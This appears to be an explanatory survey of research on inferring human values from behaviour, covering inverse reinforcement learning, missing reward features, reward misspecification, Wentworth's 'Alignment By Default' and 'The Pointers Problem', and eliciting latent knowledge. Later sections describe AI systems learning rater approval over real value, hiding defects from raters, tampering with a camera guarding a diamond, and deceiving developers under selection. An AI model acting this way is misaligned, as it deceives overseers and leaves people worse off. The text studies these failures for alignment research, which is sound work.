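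Even the ratio is right only if β is the same for both sets of choices. Suppose the person was tired when choosing between rooms 2 and 4, so that β was 1 for the first set of choices and 0.5 for the second. The same percentages then imply weights of (4, 3), so shelter counts for three quarters as much as food rather than half as much.

Some noise in a person's choices helps reveal the relative sizes of their weights. A person who always chose room 2 over room 3, and room 3 over room 4, would reveal only the order of the weights, so (2, 1.9) would fit as well as (100, 1). The watcher would have to offer a finer choice, such as one between certain shelter and a door that leads to food with probability p and otherwise to an empty room. Someone with weights of (2, 1) would switch to the door once p exceeded one half.

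### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell described this kind of degeneracy in 2000. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports that Amin and Singh later divided such ambiguities into two kinds. The first kind is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the order of preference unchanged. The second kind disappears once the watcher has seen the agent behave optimally in enough different environments, as with A and B once room 1 was locked.

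In a limited set of environments, some differences in values never show in behaviour. Suppose every walk between the rooms starts and ends outside a corridor. A person who gains 5 on entering the corridor and loses 5 on leaving it will choose the same walks as someone who doesn't care about corridors. If "entering" and "leaving" are both on the list of features, weights of 5 and −5 fit the observed walks as well as two zeros. Skalse and colleagues call this problem *partial identifiability* and have worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable under each of several kinds of data.

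Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues encountered the problem with simulated drivers on 714 segments of Shanghai's road network. Each driver put weights on fuel savings, comfort and time savings. One driver's true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the algorithm inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Apart from ties, both sets of weights produced the same routes. Roads that saved time usually saved fuel too, so the algorithm could give fuel some weight and still predict the routes correctly.

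The error would show if a new road broke the pattern. Suppose it saved one unit of time but used four more units of fuel, with equal comfort. The real driver would take it, for a gain of 0.67. The learned weights give a gain of 0.447 from the time saved and a loss of 0.592 from the extra fuel, so the watcher would predict that the driver stays on the old road. The watcher therefore needs both the correct features and observations of people in situations where those features vary separately.

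### Values or mistakes

So far the watcher has assumed that the person tends to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens without this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy that specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows.

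The trouble is that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. Even a watcher who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not rule out a single reward. Suppose the person always goes to the room with food. All of these explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Food | Picks the best option |
| Nothing | Follows this policy whatever the reward is |
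| To do exactly what this policy prescribes | Picks the best option |
| To avoid doing what this policy prescribes | Picks the worst option |
| To avoid food | Picks the worst option |

Most people would dismiss all but the top row as absurd. A natural way to justify this is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argued that it does not help:

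1. Anyone who has a program for a planner and a reward can run the planner on the reward to get the policy. So the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that explains it.
2. It takes only a little more code to turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs in the middle three rows. For example, the planner can be "ignore the reward and follow this policy", with a reward that is always zero.
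3. These pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of the behaviour.
4. The pair in the bottom row is the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so it is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a real person is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to cover such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the account would have to include judgements that the person's behaviour doesn't settle. They give reasons for the conjecture but don't prove it.

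The result also depends on the programming language, since the sensible pair would be the simplest in a language that represented it with a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. That seems a fair requirement. Occam's razor still fails if simplicity takes account of a program's running time as well as its length. The bottom row is the most troubling because it doesn't rely on the conjecture. It shows that simplicity alone is not enough to distinguish a competent person who wants food from a perfectly incompetent one who hates it.

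Shared features rule out only some of the absurd explanations. If the reward must be a weighted sum of food and shelter, it usually can't be "to do exactly what this policy prescribes", because no weights on food and shelter express that. But zero weights and reversed weights are always possible. In the choice example, β = −1 with weights of (−2, −1) fits the 73 and 88 per cent exactly as well as β = 1 with weights of (2, 1). Researchers sensibly exclude the reversed weights by requiring β to be positive, but the choices provide no evidence for that requirement.

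### Assumptions that separate the two

Philosophers studied this problem long before anyone tried to solve it with machine learning. In the early 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis both wrote about *radical interpretation*, the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of the three in advance. Lewis asked in 1974 how all the physical facts about a person could determine the answers. Both philosophers relied on principles of charity, under which the interpreter favours accounts that make the person broadly reasonable, and assuming that β is positive is a very simple principle of this kind.

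Armstrong and Mindermann draw a similar conclusion. They note that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a machine infer the rest. Their theorem rules out learning values with no assumptions about how people choose, but leaves open learning them with modest ones.

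The most common assumption is that people choose better options more often. This handles random slips but not systematic mistakes, so someone who misses the same train every week would appear to want to miss it. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the planner and inferred the biases and preferences together. This should work well when the list of biases is right, though a bias that isn't on the list may still be mistaken for a value.

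One could also look at how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls with a full house that loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, though Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Alice makes the same call under both explanations, even though her reward under one is exactly the negative of her reward under the other.

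If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might see whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because her chances were high or low. But we would first have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour. So inferring values from a decision procedure requires identifying features, just as inferring them from behaviour does.

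*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) adds assumptions about beliefs and about how values relate to each other. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may have wanted tuna and misread the label. An observer who already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he probably made a mistake.

An observer can also infer some values from others. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. If the vaccination reduces her chance of flu from 10 to 4 per cent, and having flu is worth −100 to her, the vaccination is worth 6. An observer who only listed weights might record "being vaccinated" as something she values for its own sake, and predict that she would still want it if flu died out. De Font-Reaulx argues that tracing values back to their reasons would also help predict what people want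 in situations they have never faced. For example, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because we know that people value their health.

This seems a useful addition to a list of weights, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. It assumes that people pursue their goals fairly sensibly, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that this sort of assumption can't be inferred from behaviour.

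### Features learned from many people's choices

In practice, somebody also has to supply the features. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learned them from many people's choices in order to adapt language models to individual users. Developers usually train one reward model on everybody's choices between pairs of answers. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, such a model can only favour the majority's answer or compromise.

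Barreto and colleagues give person h the reward

r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y)

for answer y to prompt x. During training, a neural network learns the features φ from all the raters' choices, along with a separate list of weights for each rater. The only extra information needed is which choices came from the same rater. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the method fits only the weights, which is a simple statistical problem called logistic regression.

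They tested this with simulated people on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 prompts with pairs of answers. Each simulated person liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its share of adverbs. They did not give the network these properties. It learned 32 features, from 60 raters by default, and was then tested on predicting the choices of 500 new users.

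| Choices seen from each new user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward model for everybody was right 62.6 per cent of the time. Personal weights did worse than this after five choices but clearly better after ten. Fitting personal weights to the single model's internal features raised accuracy only to 62.9 per cent. This method also combined shared features with personal weights, but its features came from training that ignored who made each choice, and they apparently missed much of what people disagreed about.

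Their theory also suggests that, for learning shared features, it is better to ask many people than to collect many choices from a few. With a fixed number of raters, the bound they prove on the gap between training error and error on new users never falls to zero, however many choices each rater makes. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when each choice comes from a newly drawn rater.

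The simulated people were easier to learn about than real people because they never chose at random and cared equally strongly about all 13 properties, differing only in which ones they liked. Barreto and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, which replaced the simulated people with eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on human choices. After 50 choices from a reward model left out of training, their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each reward model represents an average over many people, which probably hides some of the disagreement the method is meant to capture.

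None of the simulated users cared about a property that the raters ignored. Barreto and colleagues tested new users whose likes were distributed differently from the raters', and their method performed much better than the single model, but this changed only the weights, not the features. The features are fixed before a new user arrives, so someone who cares about something else gets whichever weights on the existing features fit best. Barreto and colleagues say that hand-made features should be easy to add, but somebody would first have to notice that one was missing. If a user's choices remained hard to predict after 90 examples, that might be a sign of a missing feature.

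### Features that stand for named values

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues use named values, such as comfort or efficiency, as features. They assume that the members of a society roughly agree on how well each option serves each value, which they call a common *grounding*, and differ only in the weights they give the values. Their method learns the grounding from experts, who compare pairs of action sequences and say how much better one serves a given value. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer each agent's weights from the agent's behaviour.

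Besides the simulated drivers, they tested simulated firefighters in a burning building with 1,200 possible states. The firefighters balanced professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). With the true grounding, the method recovered all six pairs of weights almost exactly. With a learned grounding, which contained some errors, every weight was still within 0.002 of the truth, and the results predicted over 99 per cent of preferences between random action sequences. So inferring weights can work very well when the features are right and vary separately, at least for agents that behave as the method assumes.

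The method cannot represent some people's values. It does not allow negative weights, so it could at best describe the driver who tried to hit other cars as indifferent to collisions. It also uses the same definition of each value for everyone. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues acknowledge that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. They consider agreement more likely in settings such as medicine, where professions have settled on what their values mean. If a person meant something else by fairness, the method would still infer how much weight they give to the experts' definition.

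In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn the grounding from the society's members instead of from experts. Each agent compares pairs of action sequences and reports which one serves each value better and which one it prefers overall. The algorithm learns one grounding for all agents and sorts them into groups, each with its own weights.

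In a smaller firefighter world, with 15 agents and five true sets of weights, the algorithm usually found four groups, and the group weights predicted 96.8 per cent of the agents' preferences on new pairs. In a driving world with 28 agents and 14 sets of weights, it found four to six groups and predicted 90.8 per cent. Grouping pools data from agents with similar values, but an agent with unusual weights is assigned the weights of the nearest group.

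Because the agents answer separately about meaning and preference, their answers could also show that an agent means something different by a value. The algorithm currently averages over such disagreements to find the grounding that best fits the whole society. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues leave individual agents' groundings to future work.

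## What goes wrong when a valued feature is missing or drawn differently

The watcher in the choice example inferred weights of (2, 1) on food and shelter, which fitted the person's choices perfectly. But suppose the person doesn't care about food. They like company, and other people tend to gather where the food is. Their true weights are (0, 1, 2) on food, shelter and company.

| Room | Food | Shelter | Company | Worth to the person | Worth according to the watcher |
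|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (new) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The watcher has no column for company, so rooms 2 and 5 look the same to it. It predicts that the person will choose room 5 over room 3 about 73 per cent of the time, but the person does so 27 per cent of the time.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the watcher's formula and the true one give every room the same worth as long as company always comes with food. The weights would even pass a test on room 1, which has food and shelter, if there were people in it. A good fit to behaviour, even in new situations, therefore doesn't show that the features are right. Comparing the watcher's encoding with the person's might not reveal the gap either, since CKA can be close to 1 when a low-variance feature is missing.

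*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes rewards that give the right considerations the wrong importance from rewards that use the wrong considerations to capture a concept. No weights on food and shelter could give rooms 2 and 5 different values, so changing the weight of 2 on food would not be enough, though that weight looks like the first kind of error.

The watcher has also mistaken a means for an end, because food matters to this person only for the company it brings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can cause severe misalignment. In its main example, an agent can stay at an intermediate goal and keep collecting a small reward, or move on to the final goal. The final goal gives a much larger reward but commits the agent to spending a very long time elsewhere. Staying gives a higher average reward, so the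 agent never reaches the final goal. A machine using the watcher's weights might similarly fill empty rooms with food.

### When the person has missed something

An observer who knows about something a person hasn't noticed can also misjudge what that person wants. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane they haven't noticed. An observer who assumes they know about the lane may conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

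One study used mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Large blue blocks stood in the way, but some had light blue notches that a person could walk through. A simulated person who didn't realize the notches were passable treated the whole block as solid, and sometimes went to the yellow goal because the pink one seemed out of reach.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person plans with the true map. Rane and colleagues instead inferred the reward R and the person's simplified picture of the maze, T̃, together:

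P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In the hardest case, the person preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. When the person understood notches, both methods did about the same. The joint method needed the one maze where the pink goal was accessible without notches. If the person had gone to yellow in all three, their paths would have fitted either preference equally well.

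Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70 per cent correctly inferred the preference for pink, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three cases. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but these figures come from only four cases. The instructions also warned participants that people might not be paying attention to the notches, so the study shows that people can allow for someone else's incomplete picture when prompted, but is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

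There is also a theoretical bound on how much a learner can lose by ignoring the person's simplified picture:

loss ≤ γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between the true and imagined results of an action)

The difference ranges from 0 to 2. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, no loss can exceed 20, but the bound rises above 20 once the difference exceeds about 0.22. Mistaking a notch for a wall gives a difference of 2, so the bound is uninformative for these mazes, and the simulations are better evidence that the problem is serious.

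Rane and colleagues gave their method only two pictures of the maze to choose between. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. An observer would first have to consider that a person might overlook the bike lane.

### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

A wrong prediction about room 5 does little harm by itself, but a machine that changes the world to maximise the reward it has learned can do much more. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) identified the conditions under which maximising a reward that omits some of what a person values is certain to make that person worse off.

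One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system's reward covers only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose none of the amounts can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

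| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the system's reward increases the true value at first, so early results would make the reward look good. The true value then falls below its starting point while the reward keeps rising.

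In the general model, the person always prefers more of every attribute, and all the attributes draw on limited resources. The machine's reward increases with some attributes and leaves out at least one. The machine then optimises this reward as far as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value will eventually fall below any level you choose, however low, under two further conditions:

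1. For every level of value, the states of the world that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table it can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

The first condition is also necessary for the guarantee, and it excludes some simple cases. Suppose £1 buys either food worth 3 to a person or companionship worth 2. A machine whose objective includes only food will keep giving up companionship to buy more food, but the person still gains 1 each time. With diminishing returns, the hundredth loaf is worth less than the companionship it replaces, so the machine does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough to satisfy the first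 condition. Diminishing returns seem realistic for most things people want, but the assumption that a machine will optimise without limit seems less realistic.

The paper also considers ways to prevent the loss. If the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, any gain in its reward is a real gain. But it's hard to hold an attribute steady without knowing what it is. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the reward to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others, provided the machine works slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. It also requires a person who can tell which attributes matter most, including those the current reward leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting how hard a machine optimises, an approach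 that at least doesn't require a complete list of attributes.

### Noticing that no weights fit

A watcher might discover that a feature is missing because no set of weights explains the person's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the choice noise β to detect this. Researchers often fix β in advance, but here the robot estimated it along with the weights. If β was low for every set of weights, the person's behaviour seemed random given the robot's features, which suggested that they cared about something it didn't represent.

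Twelve people moved a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features included distance from the laptop but not distance from the person. When people tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, β was low for all weights, as intended.

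The method failed when people started from a different position. Some of the movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these people were protecting the laptop. The food and company example has the same problem, but this case involved real people. Other participants took a path that ignored the laptop, and combining all twelve demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

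A feature drawn differently can cause the opposite error. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the robot's features. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best movement was to go straight down and stay there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because this felt more natural. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt to the robot, although it could infer the aim from all twelve demonstrations together.

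Estimating β reduced the damage from missing features. In a further study, twelve people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. The robot compared each push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. A push much harder than necessary was probably meant to change something else, so the robot learned less from it. When people corrected the angle of the cup, which the robot didn't represent, this method ended up significantly closer to what they wanted than one with a fixed β. The two methods didn't differ significantly when people corrected a feature the robot represented.

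But a missing feature can also look like ordinary noise. Suppose half the rooms with food also have company, and the watcher treats all the rooms with food as the same. The person will choose food over shelter 50 per cent of the time, food over nothing 69 per cent of the time, and shelter over nothing 73 per cent of the time. Weights of 0.9 on both food and shelter predict 50, 71 and 71 per cent, and 100 choices of each kind would be too few to distinguish these predictions from the real percentages. The watcher would do better to check whether people treat rooms differently that its features don't distinguish. For example, rooms 2 and 5 both have food, but the person chooses room 2 over room 3 in 73 per cent of choices and room 5 over room 3 in only 27 per cent.

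### Asking people for the feature

A watcher that suspects a missing feature can ask about it directly instead of inferring it from choices. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the robot asked for a new feature whenever β fell below a threshold. The person then moved the arm from a position where the feature was strong to one where it was weak, such as from directly above the laptop to a safe distance. A neural network learned a function that decreased along each movement. A single movement recorded at 31 points gives 465 comparisons, so people don't have to provide many movements.

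Four movements were enough to teach distance from the table or the laptop, but more complicated features needed more. Twelve people who didn't know the method also taught three features in a simulator, and their errors were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. However, they were told which features to teach. Someone who wants to teach a machine about company may not realise that the machine lacks that feature, and it's hard to see how anyone could teach fairness by moving a robot arm from "fair" to "unfair".

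*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) learns features without requiring people to name or demonstrate them. People see three robot movements and choose the two that are most similar, and a network learns to encode similar movements close together. If someone pairs two very different-looking movements because both keep the coffee away from the laptop, that choice pushes the network towards representing the distance between the coffee and the laptop. People with different preferences can all help to train the same encoding, and the robot then learns each person's reward separately.

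In simulations with 1,000 questions, this method predicted new preferences better than encodings learned by reconstructing the movements or from other people's preferences. An untrained network often did better than one trained on preferences, perhaps because the trained network had learned features that only happened to correlate with what people wanted.

Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. The resulting encoding predicted the two relevant features about twice as well as an untrained network's, and it also helped predict the preferences of people whose answers hadn't contributed to it. The benefit for predicting preferences was much smaller than in the simulations. Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other, so their answers may have reflected how much each feature mattered to them as well as which features they used. The researchers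 had also explained the features beforehand, which they acknowledge came close to engineering people's representations.

More recent work focuses on choosing better questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If people always keep a cup upright but carry it at many heights, their demonstrations show what angle they want but not what height. The robot explains in words what it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to choose which preferences to ask about. But it assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so the robot cannot discover that a person cares about something missing from the list.

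*From Weights to Words* (2026) comes closer to finding new features. It looks for interpretable dimensions behind choices in moral dilemmas, and uses a language model's comparisons to score each choice on every dimension. The dimensions then serve as shared features for learning individual preferences. This could add "company" to the watcher's list without anybody having to think of it in advance. But the result then depends on the language model's concepts. If the model's concept of "fair" differs from people's, that difference will affect everyone's inferred values.

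### Learning ten kinds of value judgement

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a machine learns people's value judgements better if the actions it represents as similar are the ones people consider similar. They used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, and another 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, with 20 people per scale.

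Twenty language models each provided similarities between the same actions. A simple learning program used one model's similarities at a time and could not change them. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions and received roughly the average human rating as a reward. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. The program estimates a new action's rating from the ratings of similar actions it has tried, so it will misjudge actions if the model's similarities place stealing a quarter close to paying for coffee.

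The table below shows how well a model's agreement with people's similarity judgments predicted its score on the new actions. The last two columns compare the scores from people's own judgments with those from a control that treated descriptions of similar length as similar.

| Judgement | Correlation between agreement and score | Average rating using people's similarities | Average rating using length |
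|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 71 | 52 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 69 | 43 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 60 | 39 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 54 | 42 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 58 | 40 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 58 | 41 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 72 | 48 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 85 | 51 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 60 | 42 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 66 | 43 |

More human-like similarities went with better scores for nine of the ten judgements. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty was the exception because it depends on a person's own abilities. But even for difficulty, people's similarities scored much better than length, so they evidently contained some useful information about it.

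The correlations alone could mean that better models are both more human-like and more useful for other reasons. A further experiment makes this less likely. Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarities towards people's, and the program's performance improved for every model. But when the reward was the length of the description, the program learned faster from similarities in length than from human-like ones.

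When its similarities were more human-like, the program sometimes chose slightly more actions rated below 50 while it was still learning. This happened with morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that these extra choices were mostly rated just below 50, and that the program made far fewer very bad choices.

The benefit was much smaller when language models chose the actions themselves. Nine models, most of them chatbots, made almost no immoral choices, and their agreement with people had a correlation of only 0.1 with their scores. They had presumably already learned about human moral judgements, so they had less need to infer them from similar actions. The ratings were averages over people in the United States, which hides any differences in what people mean by words such as "fair".

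The models' similarities did not match people's very closely. The highest correlation was 0.40, for GPT-4. The newer GPT-4o scored 0.36, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.15. AI models have changed so much since GPT-4o's release in 2024 that these figures are a poor guide to current models. A single correlation also doesn't show which distinctions the models draw differently. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions, because the researchers asked people how similar two actions were but asked the GPT models how related they were. Refusing to pay for a taxi, for example, is closely related to paying for a cup of coffee, but not very similar to it.

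## Whether a model's concept of human values can be found and used

A machine that already had a good concept of what people value might offer a short cut. Developers could find that concept inside the machine and make it the machine's goal, without inferring a long list of weights from people's behaviour. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, suggested that ordinary training might even do this without any special effort. The argument has four steps:

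1. A system that learns to predict the world will form features for the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people.
2. It will also form a concept of human values that is simple to read out, perhaps from a few neurons.
3. If developers then train the system on human judgements, the easiest way for it to do well will be to use this concept.
4. The system will therefore pursue what people value, and not something that only resembled it during training.

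Wentworth gave the first two steps about a 70 per cent chance, and the other two 10 to 20 per cent if the first two hold. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14 per cent. The essay's overall estimate is about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run.

### Human values or only their ingredients

Wentworth compares human values to trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but finding them in it would take a lot of work. Many image networks, by contrast, have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is one too, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

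The last part of this analogy is the weakest. In comments on the essay, Wentworth was fairly confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are, because values vary more between cultures than the category "tree" does. Wentworth later said that the 70 per cent referred to the inputs, and raised it to at least 85. On that reading, the figure supports step 1, but there is no estimate for step 2.

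"Human values" is also ambiguous. A reviewer of the essay said it could mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, or what people mean when they use the phrase. The reviewer couldn't have recognised an example of the first. A model that learns from language will pick up the second, but the reviewer thought that meaning was full of contradictions and a poor thing to maximise.

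Yudkowsky expects a machine to share some of our concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons. He expects much less overlap in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an argument is easy to understand if following it takes little effort, so a machine with nothing like effort may have no such category. He considers human values heavily reflective, and much of what people want does concern their own feelings and their control over their own lives.

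One reply is that people are part of the world the machine has to predict, so what a person finds easy is a fact about that person, and that treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them. This seems right for language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that such training produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now".

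But a good predictor of people needs several concepts of this kind, because what people say they value, what they act as if they value and what they would endorse after more thought can all differ. The machine may therefore have the concept the developers want along with several others they could easily mistake for it.

### Values that refer to a person's own world model

A machine that has the right concept still has to work out what the concept applies to. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own world models. People care about things they infer from the light that reaches their eyes, such as whether a friend is happy, rather than about the light itself. They also want the friend to actually be happy, not just look happy.

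Some of the things people value may not exist. Suppose somebody wants ghosts to be happy. If the machine uses this person's world model, it will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts. If it uses its own model, the wish no longer refers to anything. The machine could try to infer what the person would want if they stopped believing in ghosts, but the original wish doesn't determine the answer.

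Natural latents make it easier to find and use a model's concept of things like trees. They help less with a concept like happiness, because two people can have the same smile when one of them is miserable.

People also care about things that never affect their choices. Someone may hope that a stranger they will never meet is happy, but their behaviour won't reveal this hope if they can't affect the stranger's happiness. De Font-Reaulx uses the term *value generalization problem* for the task of predicting the rest of a person's values from the few they can demonstrate.

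### What the person values or what the rater approves

*The Pointers Problem* also describes how training on human judgements can go wrong. In its example, a person ranks possible worlds using pictures from a machine. A genocide is taking place in one world, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. The person ranks another world low because its pictures include news reports of mass graves. From these rankings, the machine may learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

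The machine has then learned what the person will approve, which is close to what the person values but not the same. For example, suppose a machine repairs rooms to keep somebody dry, and a rater judges each repair from a photograph.

| What the machine does | Does the person stay dry? | Does the rater approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Mends the roof | Yes | Yes |
| Fits a new roof | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the hole | No | No |
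| Hides the hole behind a painted ceiling | No | Yes |

The first three jobs fit both concepts equally well, as in the case of the watcher who couldn't separate food from company. But here the labels come from the rater. If the developers add the fourth job to the training data, the rater will approve it, and training will favour approval over dryness. More data of this kind makes the problem worse. A different kind of check would help, such as sending the rater to the room when it rains.

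Wentworth's hope for step 3 depends on the judgements being noisy. Suppose the raters are wrong about 50 jobs in 1,000. If their mistakes are random, a machine that tracks approval can't predict them, so it does no better than one that tracks dryness, and both match the raters on 950 jobs. If all the mistakes involve painted ceilings, a machine that tracks approval can match the raters on all 1,000. The data has to be good enough to point to the concept of value but too messy for the machine to work out how the raters produce it. Wentworth says there may be no data that meets both conditions. A more capable machine would presumably find more of the pattern in people's mistakes, which would make the second condition harder to meet.

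Another reviewer restated the argument in terms of how much data the model needs. A concept takes fewer labels to learn if it is simple to express in features the model already has. But a model that predicts people well probably has a simple concept of approval too, so this doesn't favour learning human values over learning approval.

Developers could also try many kinds of training and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. Wentworth expects deception to be the main way this fails, even if no system intends to deceive, because developers would be selecting systems that look good to them.

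### Asking the machine what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the same difficulty with a much simpler concept than value. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

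One proposal is to add a *reporter*, which answers questions using the predictor's internal activity. People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also be honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two disagree only when the person would be wrong, and people can't label those cases correctly. If a person mislabels a training case, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

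Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so the possibility that this one could produce a human simulator is enough for them to reject it. They don't estimate how often it would. Their example is easier than human values in one respect, since everybody understands what it means for a diamond to be in a vault. A method that can't get an honest answer about the diamond is unlikely to get one about whether people are better off.

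One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, while a direct translator can tell them apart, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ between the two. A reporter might still earn this reward by responding to a difference unrelated to the diamond.

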